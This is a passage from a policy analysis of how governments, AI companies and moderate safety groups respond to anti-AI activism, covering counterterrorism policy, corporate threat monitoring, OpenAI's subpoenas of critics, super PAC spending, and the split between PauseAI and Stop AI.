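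China leaves very little room for an open AI protest movement. Organisers need police permission for a march and rarely get it, and the authorities can detain people for vaguely defined public order offences. Chinese researchers who worry about AI can advise the government or publish, but the authorities would probably shut down a Chinese equivalent of Stop AI after its first blockade. Western groups that want a global treaty therefore can't expect street protest in Beijing to match their own.

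| | Can property damage with no danger to life count as terrorism? | Can the government ban a domestic group? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not under the main definition of domestic terrorism, though the sentencing enhancement can apply | No |
| Britain | Yes, if the damage is serious | Yes |
| European Union | Yes, if destruction is extensive and likely to cause major economic loss | Depends on the country |

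### The case for prevention and the objections to it

Officials argue that the police should stop political violence before anyone dies. In NSPM-7, Trump cited the killings of Kirk and of a health insurance executive, among other attacks, and said a new strategy would let police intervene in conspiracies before they led to violence. In *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025), the White House promised to disrupt "all stages" of organised political violence.

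Prevention is a reasonable aim, and the AI cases include some warning signs. The suspect in the Altman case had allegedly talked about killing chief executives months before the attack, and investigators might have stopped him if they had known. The police also had good reason to act when Stop AI reported that its co-founder had become dangerous.

Trump's theory of political violence fits these cases badly, though. He wrote that such violence "does not emerge organically" and results from sophisticated, organised campaigns. If so, it makes sense to look for the organisers and their funders. But prosecutors have described no organisation behind the firebombing, and analysts have found no unified movement behind the attacks on AI targets. Investigators who look for funders in such a case are likely to end up examining the records of lawful advocacy groups, because those are the organisations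 in the field that have funders.

Civil liberties groups object mostly to the way the policy treats beliefs. FIRE, a free speech organisation that often defends conservatives, argues that both NSPM-7 and Bondi's memorandum blur the line between investigating crimes and investigating ideologies. ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) describes NSPM-7 as a threat to lawful nonprofits and their donors. A contributor to Lawfare, a national security law website, objected that "antifa" is so vague a term that officials can apply it to protest movements that have never been violent. The Intercept (2026) criticised the May strategy for formalising a "drastic shift" in whom counterterrorism targets.

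Some of these objections are more about what officials might do than what they have written. Bondi's footnote forbids investigations based solely on protected speech, but this is a weak safeguard because "solely" allows an investigation that starts with speech and adds a minor offence. Kaufmyn's trespass conviction could be that offence. Bondi also told the FBI to pay cash rewards for information that leads to the arrest of terrorist leaders, which gives people with a grudge a reason to exaggerate.

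The administration's critics also accuse it of neglecting more serious threats. Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee say that the Justice Department and FBI have lost more than 15,000 employees and moved many agents to immigration work. The Democrats have an obvious partisan motive, but analysts who spend time on harmless material, such as the minutes of a budget committee, do have less time to find someone planning an arson attack.

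Heavy-handed monitoring could also deprive the police of their best source of information, the activists themselves. Stop AI's members knew about its co-founder before the authorities did, and they went to the police voluntarily. They might hesitate next time if they thought reporting someone would put the whole group in a terrorism database. No study has tested this with AI groups, but the risk gives officials a practical reason to distinguish carefully between a radical group and a violent former member.

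### What would make the response harsher or milder

So far, the people who go to those town halls have won more from governments than any other opponents. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new bills about data centers in Congress and state legislatures over twelve months. Only about 11 per cent of the latest set of bills offered new or larger incentives to build, compared with about 32 per cent in an earlier review. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but the way one person sorted them could not alone explain such a large shift.

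McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), written for developers, reports that by August 2026 more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions on data centers, which had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. New York had imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centers, and Texas had stopped connecting new ones to its grid until an audit was complete.

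Oklahoma made concessions too, nine years after its law against pipeline protesters. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections* (2026), the state's Republican governor held a ceremony in August for two laws, both written by Republicans. One protects ordinary customers from paying for data centers' power infrastructure, and the other strengthens groundwater protection. So a state can punish trespassers severely and still respond to complaints about water. Neither law addresses extinction, and some supporters of a treaty would consider such concessions a distraction.

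Further violence is the most likely cause of a harsher response. Trump signed NSPM-7 about two weeks after Kirk's death, so the killing of an AI executive could easily lead to new federal orders within a month. A failed attack may not prompt new orders. The White House published its counterterrorism strategy 26 days after the firebombing of Altman's home and did not list anti-tech violence among its three main threats, although officials had probably written most of the strategy before the attack. The response would depend more on the number of victims and whether the attacker belonged to a known group than on the number of attacks.

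Money could push governments in either direction. A company that loses a billion-dollar site will ask for protection, and the administration has generally been friendly to the industry. As governments and armies rely more on AI, sabotage of a data center will also look more like an attack on the country. But high electricity bills annoy voters, and state legislators answer to those voters. Federal agencies will probably concentrate on security while states and towns bargain over power, water and land.

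The government's response will also depend on who protests. Farmers at a county meeting are hard to describe as left-wing extremists when their own Republican representative agrees with them. Student climate activists are an easier target for an administration that has named the violent left as an enemy. According to the Senate report, the White House has already given reporters a list of organisations that it linked, without evidence, to protests that included vandalism at two Tesla dealerships. Foreign volunteers are even more exposed, because the State Department has announced visa restrictions for people who "enable" far-left terrorist networks, and visa applicants have few ways to challenge a refusal.

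Courts will probably stop the most extreme measures. The Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that the government can't punish someone for advocating violence unless the speech is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. A warning that AI could kill everyone falls far short of that standard. Courts offer much less protection against monitoring, since people can't sue over a file they don't know about. They may also take years to decide an appeal over a long sentence.

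Without a fatal attack, the next year will probably bring more short sentences for trespass, more monitoring that is mostly unpublicized, and more local limits on data centers. Federal terrorism charges against people who only blocked a door look unlikely. A killing would quickly change that outlook, even for groups that had nothing to do with it. PauseAI and ControlAI would still have little reason to fear prosecution, but they might face a tax inquiry, a demand for donor records or the loss of their bank account. A group that depends on one or two large funders could lose most of its income as a result.

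## How AI companies and their allies respond to activists

Since 2025, AI companies have responded to activists by hiring people to watch for threats, demanding documents through the courts, paying for political campaigns, and giving critics part of what they want. These responses have mostly affected different people. Security teams deal chiefly with individuals who threaten staff, while the subpoenas and campaign spending have affected lawful groups and legislators who had threatened nobody.

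### Whom the security teams watch

On 15 April 2026, five days after the firebombing at Sam Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's San Francisco lobby behind an employee with a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it, said the executive was "going to be killed", and said he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence, according to a Wall Street Journal article that The Currency republished.

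The man may have been dangerous, ill or sincerely trying to help, and a guard has only seconds to guess which. Anthropic keeps records to reduce this guesswork. In July it told the newspaper that it follows worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process", which helps it notice when someone's behaviour is getting worse. It was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police.

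Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, described this system in The American Prospect in September 2026 and argued that Anthropic also uses it to monitor dissent. His evidence includes a 2025 podcast in which an Anthropic security manager described a protest in a city an executive was visiting. Samdesk, a firm that sells Anthropic risk alerts, noticed that the organisers had moved the protest forward and gave the security team an hour's warning. The team then rerouted the executive into the hotel through a service entrance.

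People who protest lawfully outside a hotel usually want the person inside to see them. If companies get good at avoiding crowds, such protests will reach reporters and passers-by but seldom an executive. Avoiding a crowd is also ordinary event planning, though, and the manager's quoted remarks don't indicate whether the protest was related to AI.

Anthropic's job advertisement for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* lists "activism" among the threats to track, along with terrorism, crime and hostile states. Boguslaw found the same word in an advertisement for an investigator paid up to $230,000 a year. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* also mentions activists, but only in connection with developments that may create physical security risks. OpenAI's definition is better because it gives analysts a reason to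 ignore activism that poses no physical risk, such as petitions.

Google and Meta employ similar teams. Google's *Global Threat Analyst, Protective Intelligence* (2026) covers "disruptive events" and threats to the company's most at-risk employees, and Meta's *Protective Intelligence Manager* leads a worldwide group of analysts who assess threats to Meta's leaders. Neither advertisement mentions activism. The omission may only reflect who wrote the advertisements, since an analyst who watches for disruptive events will notice protests.

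Another Anthropic advertisement, for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, describes a job identifying threats to the company's people, facilities, operations "and reputation". The word "reputation" deserves more attention than "activism" has received. An accurate report that embarrasses the company threatens its reputation, but a security team has no business investigating the person who published it. The rest of the advertisement is about violence. Anthropic wants someone with experience in established methods of threat assessment, who will consider facts that make a person less worrying as well as more.

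### Reports to the police

Anthropic made at least nine reports to the San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned messages sent to its chatbot, Claude, or to customer support. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises police records reviewed by the San Francisco Standard, gives three examples. In June a man in Oklahoma who couldn't get a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. In July someone told Claude they would bring 20 pounds of explosive to the headquarters that afternoon. In August a user claimed to have bought a semiautomatic rifle and to have Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights".

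None of these people is known to belong to a protest group. The July user later complained by email that AI harms neurodivergent people. The Oklahoma man was angry about software glitches, and said afterwards that Anthropic had done what it was supposed to do. The man in the August case said he had been joking.

In all five chat cases Anthropic gave the police identifying details, such as a name or an email address, even when its own staff doubted the threat. In the August case it refused to hand over the messages, citing its internal policy. This keeps the conversation private, but it leaves the police with the user's name and an accusation they can't check against what he wrote.

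Companies also have a strong reason to report users to the police too often. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT activity but had not told the police. Mother Jones (2026) reports that this decision angered Canadian authorities. A needless report embarrasses one user, whereas a missed threat may lead to deaths and years of lawsuits. Anthropic has since reported a threat unrelated to its own staff. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested a Florida woman at home after she allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

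Boguslaw calls all this a "pre-crime" approach, and Common Dreams used the term in its headline, *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026). The evidence supports a narrower claim, that Anthropic watches protests, counts activism as a category of threat and reports people who threaten violence. No published case shows it reporting anyone for lawful protest. Threatening to shoot somebody can itself be a crime, so the police needn't wait for an attack.

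Boguslaw's suspicion is still reasonable, because outsiders can't check it. Anthropic did not answer his questions, and it has not published rules on who can become a person of interest, how long it keeps files on them or what it shares with the police. Its advertisements mention relationships with law enforcement. A campaigner's name could therefore pass from a company's file into a fusion center's bulletin without the campaigner knowing. Publishing rules would take Anthropic little effort and would reassure the moderate groups, whose members have the most to lose from such a file.

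Disruptive protesters have faced the more familiar response of court orders and detention. Fortune (2026) reports that Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, was booked into the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. He was held on an allegation and was not serving a sentence. Such an order is an effective way to stop one person from blocking an entrance, and it leaves everyone else free to protest.

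### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to San Francisco Foundation's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, were part of OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped to found the company and now runs a rival. In the American system, the parties to a lawsuit can subpoena people who aren't involved in it. The foundation was one of the seven, and had led a petition asking California's attorney general to block OpenAI's plan to restructure.

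Encode, a policy group with three staff, had supported the California bill SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A sheriff's deputy delivered OpenAI's demand for documents to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The company asked for any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications with Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* recounts that Calvin said no such documents existed. OpenAI also asked for communications about SB 53. Calvin waited until the bill became law to tell the story publicly.

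The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, received a nearly identical subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote in a public statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. He added that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk was paying him.

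Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to find out whether its competitors were behind these groups. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon thought this raised fair questions about Encode's funding. He also said serving a subpoena through a sheriff is standard procedure. The Decoder reports that he also claimed OpenAI never opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards.

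Kwon's explanation is a reasonable one for asking about Encode's funding. Musk had an obvious interest in hurting OpenAI, and a group that takes his side in court can expect to be asked whether he funds it. But that explanation can't justify the demand Johnston described. A list of the journalists a critic has talked to reveals almost nothing about who funds him, and it would be very useful to a company that wanted to know who was working against it. OpenAI may have wanted to learn both who funded its critics and who was working with them, or its lawyers may simply have asked for as much as possible, as lawyers often do.

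Whatever its purpose, a subpoena can hurt a small group. The group has to pay a lawyer and search years of email, and people who spoke to it in confidence start to worry. Johnston later said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the dispute. A group that can't get insurance may struggle to rent an office or recruit a board.

In other respects the subpoenas seem to have gone badly for OpenAI. SB 53 passed, two obscure organisations got national news coverage, and Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the affair didn't look great. This fits Hess and Martin's conditions for backfire, because a deputy interrupting a family's dinner looks unjust and Calvin had an audience for the story. Nobody has measured whether the groups gained donors or members as a result.

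The groups named here were all moderate organisations that write letters and briefs. OpenAI used its most coercive legal tool on them because they had taken positions in its lawsuit or on its restructuring. Stop AI had no power to prevent the restructuring.

### The "doomer" label and the money behind it

The political campaign against safety advocates targets legislators and voters. Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, run much of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have called safety advocates "doomers" and accused them of slowing American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

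The largest early group was Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national set of AI rules in place of separate state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers. Meta set up its own committees to support candidates in state elections, including in California.

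By April 2026, the sums had grown enough to worry some of the industry's natural allies. Goldman (2026), in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, noted that a leading Republican was urging the party to shun a "$300 million AI lobby". That figure covers the whole lobby, so it doesn't show how much anyone spent to defeat a particular bill or candidate.

Money at this scale probably affects legislators more through fear than through advertising. A state senator who sees what happened to Bores may decide to sponsor a bill about something else instead of AI, and that decision would leave no public record. AI safety advocates also have wealthy donors, who have given hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, mostly to research and policy organisations. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on videos and other online content.

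The label "doomer" may work better on officials than on voters. Some ads against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, which suggests that his opponents didn't expect New York Democrats to care whether he was a doomer. In Washington, more influential people have used the word. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has since launched his own super PAC, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of the technology. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI and civil rights, thinks the money on both sides has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it.

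The label does damage by linking popular policies to an unpopular prediction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. A bill that makes companies publish safety plans is easy to support, but it becomes a little harder to support if opponents can present it as the project of people who think everyone is about to die.

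After violence occurred, the companies' allies could make a second, more serious accusation, that some talk about AI encourages attacks. Following the attack on Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", as Fortune (2026) reported. He did not accuse any organisation of encouraging the attacker, but listeners who have heard of only one or two safety groups will assume he meant one of them.

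Some critics make this connection without being paid. After the Stop AI co-founder's alleged threat in November 2025, the technology blog Techdirt published *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, whose title links one man to a whole school of thought. When Altman appealed for calmer language, Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* made the obvious objection that the chief executives issue similar warnings themselves.

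### Companies that share some of the worry

Anthropic has responded differently from Lehane and Sacks. In August 2026 Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, but denied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. He blamed a general distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

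Some Anthropic staff go further than most advocates do in public. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", Anthropic's head of alignment science replied that AI could kill humanity. He put the odds at more than 10 per cent within ten years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It is hard for Anthropic to ridicule activists as "doomers" when the head of its own safety research shares their fear.

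Even so, Anthropic is not an ally of the protesters. It is still building the systems that PauseAI wants to stop, and its advertisement lists activism among threats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. If he is right, close ties with the companies weaken the movement even when the companies don't attack it.

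### What companies have conceded

The clearest concessions have gone to people who oppose data centers. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing community feedback. In January 2026 it promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers would not raise residents' bills. The residents had used public meetings, and Microsoft needed their permission to build.

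OpenAI made a larger concession to moderate critics in May 2025, when it abandoned a plan to free its business from its nonprofit parent's control. It said it had listened to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could have blocked the restructuring, so they presumably influenced the decision more than any petition did, but the petitioners had helped to get them interested. Within months, OpenAI subpoenaed some of the same critics.

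Employees have also won concessions. Google let a military contract called Project Maven lapse after thousands of its staff objected in 2018, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI, including Maven, and finds that success was often partial or reversible. It identifies six ways institutions respond to a challenge, and puts "strategic concession" in the same category as delay. That seems right, since a promise to review a policy can be a real concession or a way to delay, and it may take a year to tell which.

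The cases collected by Pi and colleagues suggest that challengers do better when the harm is concrete and clearly somebody's fault, when they have a visible coalition, and when the institution has an alternative it could accept. Opponents of data centers often have all of these advantages. People who warn of extinction are describing a harm that hasn't happened yet, and the companies regard the alternative, stopping, as ruinous. The collection can't show how often companies give way, because the researchers chose cases for variety and stopped when new ones added nothing new.

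No good evidence ties any company's safety policy to disruptive protest. Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, when PauseAI was four months old and Stop AI did not exist. Sixteen companies made similar promises at a government-organised summit in May 2024. Altman recently called for an international body to govern AI safety, but Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* points out that he has been asking for one for years. Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic did not stop the company's work. Protest may have influenced some of these decisions indirectly, by making politicians or staff more anxious, and companies would have good reason not to admit it.

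### When conceding pays and when smearing pays

A company that faces both moderate and radical activists could make a concession to the moderates in order to isolate the radicals. The moderates would then have a success to show their supporters and a reason to keep their distance from anyone who might spoil it. Alternatively, the company could associate the moderates with the radicals so that legislators avoid both.

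Suppose a strict law would cost a company $1 billion and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, for an expected loss of $300 million. The company could spend $20 million publishing detailed safety tests, which would make the law look less necessary, or $10 million linking the law's supporters to a violent attack. The accusation would make the law less likely to pass if people believed it, but more likely if journalists or employees showed that it was unfair.

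| Company's choice | Chance of the law | Expected loss from the law | Cost of the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% | $300 million | $0 | $300 million |
| Publish safety tests | 25% | $250 million | $20 million | $270 million |
| Smear, and people believe it | 24% | $240 million | $10 million | $250 million |
| Smear, and it is exposed | 40% | $400 million | $10 million | $410 million |

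The smear is the cheapest choice only if it is unlikely to be exposed. If the probability of exposure is *e*, the smear's expected cost is 250 + 160*e* million dollars, which is below 270 million only when *e* is less than 0.125. A company with many researchers who privately agree with the advocates should expect a leak, and it also has to recruit more such people, so it has more to fear from exposure than an investment firm does.

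A violent attack changes these numbers in the company's favour. The accusation sounds more believable, so fewer people will object to it and *e* falls. Nonviolent disruption could do the opposite. If blockades worried voters enough to raise the law's chance to 50 per cent, and publishing the tests would cut that chance by 10 points instead of 5, conceding would save $80 million instead of $30 million. But that depends on disruption making a law more likely, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

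Whether the company makes a concession also depends on what the moderates demand. If a pause would cost it $2 billion, the company would rather accept the law than pause, even if the law were certain to pass. It can therefore make a deal with a group that wants published safety tests, but it has nothing to offer PauseAI short of a pause. So a threatening radical flank is more likely to help groups such as Encode than groups that want development to stop, even though all of them use moderate methods. The concession might even divide the moderates, with some seeing it as progress and others as a bribe.

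The model treats the company as a single actor weighing costs and benefits, but the security team, lawyers, lobbyists and safety researchers respond to activists separately, sometimes with conflicting aims. No public document shows any AI company deliberately choosing to isolate radicals or smear moderates, and Lehane may simply have been angry about the attempt to burn down his boss's house.

### What companies will probably do next

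Higher security spending is the easiest response to predict, because nobody at a company gets blamed for hiring too many guards. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* quotes an executive at a protection firm who has seen a "clear uptick" in demand from technology companies. Security teams will probably file more police reports, mostly about angry or unwell customers, and monitor more protests. Unless the companies publish rules about whom they keep files on, activists will assume the files include them.

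More subpoenas are likely when critics join a lawsuit against a company or ask a regulator to block a deal. OpenAI's experience should make the next company ask for less, though lawyers in a large case don't always care about bad publicity. Small groups can prepare cheaply by finding a lawyer in advance and keeping clear records of who funds them.

Campaign money will keep going to fights over particular bills and candidates. Meta and the investors behind Leading the Future will probably continue to oppose state laws, while Anthropic supports some of them, so legislators will hear AI companies disagree. This helps moderate groups, because a politician who supports a safety law can point to an AI company that agrees. Anthropic's support also lets opponents keep claiming that the advocates work for Anthropic.

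Companies will most likely concede more on electricity bills, published tests and outside inspection, all of which they can afford. Protest is very unlikely to make any of them halt development unilaterally, because each believes its rivals would carry on. If an executive were murdered, companies such as OpenAI would be much readier to blame "doomers" by name. Anthropic would find that harder, but its guards might stop letting any activists into the building.

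## How moderate safety advocates deal with radical groups

A moderate group has little control over what a radical one does, but it can condemn the radicals, keep quiet, work with them, or set strict rules for its own members and expel anyone who breaks them. Each choice affects how easily outsiders can tell the groups apart, and so whether the radicals make the moderates look more reasonable or damage their reputation.

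### The split between PauseAI and Stop AI

Stop AI's founders broke with PauseAI because they wanted to block doors and risk jail. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." The tactics they wanted belong to a tradition of nonviolent obstruction that *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (Sharp, 1973) catalogued. PauseAI forbids its volunteers to trespass or chain themselves to anything, and its protesters mostly stand in one place and make speeches.

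A ban on lawbreaking is a good dividing line because outsiders can check whether a group follows it. A reporter can find out whether police have arrested a group's members, but can't easily measure whether its tone is responsible. PauseAI lost some very determined activists because of its ban, along with whatever influence it had to calm them down.

Stop AI soon began confronting others in the AI safety field. According to Transformer, one of its protesters jumped on stage in February 2025 at a conference of effective altruists, the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. In April another protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who warns about the same dangers as Stop AI. These disruptions probably helped the moderates a little, because anyone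 watching could see that the groups were not allies.

The separation seems less clear in the details. In November 2025 PauseAI US said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". Transformer noted that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the Stop AI co-founder who later allegedly threatened OpenAI's staff. Both statements can be true if the protest took place before Stop AI was founded. In March 2026 Elmore spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco, in which Stop AI also took part. Attending the same rally isn't coordination, but a hostile editor could use a photograph of it to suggest otherwise.

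### Condemning violence and disciplining members

After the November 2025 threat, Stop AI had to disown one of its founders. Members had first called the police early that week, after he allegedly assaulted a colleague, but the call led to nothing. They then handled the matter privately for several days. When he missed a court date and they found his home empty and unlocked, they called the police again and warned the AI companies. Stop AI publicly disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms". Its warnings made the disavowal easier to believe, though a critic could still question the delay between the two calls.

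In April 2026, online commentators called the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home a "PauseAI activist", although he had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said he had attended none of the group's events and joined none of its campaigns. It also admitted that a moderator had started to delete his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped once colleagues realised that investigators might need them. The disclosure was sensible, since a reporter who discovered the deletions later would have suspected a cover-up.

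*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) begins with sympathy for Altman's family and calls the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". It then argues that most people already want a pause and that concern about advanced AI is the consensus among leading experts. Mixing campaign claims with a condemnation seems unwise, because a reader who disputes the claims may start to doubt the condemnation too.

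Stop AI said the suspect had also joined its public forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone firmly answered yes. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also meant the group learned nothing more about him. A moderator who gets that question might do better to ask why the person wants to know.

Rules for members can't fully solve this problem, because newspapers treat posting on a group's forum as nearly the same as belonging to the group. PauseAI could close its forum to strangers, but it would then lose recruits and a chance to notice worrying people. Vetting volunteers for roles has fewer drawbacks. The group says about 200 people apply to volunteer each month and that newcomers arrive faster than it can take them in, so it can turn some away without running short of volunteers.

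In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a podcast host, to lead its public engagement, and parted with him about two weeks later over his language. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman regretted the language and said he had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the companies down. Parting with him protected the center's name but did not remove him from the movement. He soon started another organisation and still speaks publicly about extinction.

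### When to speak and when to keep quiet

A moderate group can reasonably stay silent after an attack if few people have connected the two. A condemnation may change the minds of people who already blame the group, but it may also suggest the connection to others. Suppose it persuades half of those who blame the group, but leads 5 per cent of everyone else to suspect a link (both figures are invented). It then helps only if more than about 9 per cent of the audience blamed the group beforehand. Among people who followed the story, the share who blamed PauseAI was probably above any such threshold, so PauseAI was right to speak. A small research institute that nobody has mentioned might be wise to wait until someone asks.

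Nonviolent lawbreaking is harder to respond to than a firebombing. Almost every advocate will condemn an attempt to burn down a house, and few will lose friends over it. But many of a moderate group's own supporters may admire somebody who goes to jail for sitting in a doorway. The group may lose those supporters if it condemns her, but praising her would make its own rules on tactics less clear. It can instead say that it doesn't use such tactics and leave the judgement to others, which is honest but will irritate people on both sides.

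Some critics want moderates to do more than cut ties with lawbreakers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the AI Panic newsletter, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but is "raising the stakes about doom". Condemning lawbreakers can't satisfy this complaint, because it concerns the groups' central message. PauseAI would have to stop telling people that AI might kill them, which would be both dishonest and pointless if it believes the warning.

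Working with radicals is the riskiest choice for a moderate group's reputation, but it has some advantages. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate groups benefited from using many different tactics towards one agreed goal. She suggested that groups worried about AI might find such a goal if they met regularly. Meetings could also prevent badly timed protests, such as a blockade on the morning of a visit to Congress. However, they would give opponents evidence that the groups are one organisation, and if a blockade did happen, they would give prosecutors a reason to ask who knew about it.

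PauseAI's leaders see a role for radicals but won't ally with all of them. They want groups to do different jobs and, ideally, stay in contact. Groups can divide the work without planning it together. In London, PauseAI's November march and the 5 December march were separate events, and Mills names Extinction Rebellion as a co-organiser of the second. Separate marches make it easier to see what each group wants, but they also make each crowd smaller, and a march's value lies mostly in its size.

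### What is known about disavowal

None of the radical flank experiments described earlier was designed to test whether condemning radicals protects moderates, but they offer some hints. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the moderates gained support without condemning anybody, so people may draw the contrast themselves if they see both groups clearly. In the American experiment by Dasch and colleagues, readers learned that the two groups had once been united, and the moderates' overall gain was not significant. Readers of news stories about Stop AI usually learn something similar, that its founders came from PauseAI.

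Press coverage gives mixed evidence on whether public condemnations work. Goldman reported both groups' condemnations in her first paragraph, so the statements did reach readers. Techdirt quoted Stop AI's disavowal of its co-founder at length but still blamed "doomer" rhetoric. A press release will seldom change committed critics' minds, but they aren't the people a moderate group most needs to persuade.

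Advice about disavowal is still mostly educated guesswork, but a direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show everyone a story about an attack and randomly assign each person to see no added statement, a condemnation, a condemnation with evidence that the group had warned the police, or a condemnation that also argues for a pause. They would need about 800 people for each version to detect an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. They should also ask people who had never heard of the group whether they now connect it with the attacker.

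### Leicht's case against a mass movement

A group that doesn't try to mobilise the public has fewer unruly supporters to disown. In September 2025, the writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates should not build a popular movement, partly for fear that protesters would embarrass them.

His most original argument is that a movement that rallies around a simple demand finds it hard to change that demand, because supporters see a change as betrayal. But useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Leicht's examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and rules triggered by a fixed amount of computation in training. A movement built on either would soon have been defending an unworkable policy. It would also struggle to know whether it was succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the figures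 to decide when to switch from seatbelts to speed limits, but AI safety campaigners have no similar way to measure whether they have prevented extinction.

As a result, Leicht expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people who dislike AI care more about jobs, children or the environment than about loss of control. A politician who wants their votes can offer them something on those issues and leave the most dangerous systems alone.

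Leicht also worries that organised support looks fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws after populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon campaigned against it. Leicht thinks the campaign worked because legislators believed the opposition was spontaneous. If safety funders had spent the previous year recruiting those conservatives, supporters of the ban could have called the opposition manufactured. PauseAI also campaigned against the ban, but he thinks its role was too small to matter.

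Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He thinks the public is very unlikely to see them that way in AI safety, where protesters and policy institutes may share funders. He would rather see narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists or young people, and he wants funders to dissociate themselves from movement-building.

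October's walkout, with its signs about water and data centers, fits his warning about drift. But it also weakens his conclusion, because a mass movement is forming whether or not safety groups build one. KQED photographed an organiser from Stop the AI Race speaking at the San Francisco rally. If safety advocates had stayed away to protect their reputations, the crowd would still have gathered but would have heard less about extinction.

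Leicht also wrote that AI safety has no policy goal as ambitious as Brexit, which once united a very mixed movement. But PauseAI has had such a goal, an international pause, since 2023. The policy may be bad or impossible, but it is simple, and it doesn't go out of date whenever a company releases a model. Leicht's objection applies better to movements for technical rules.

### PauseAI's case, and its money

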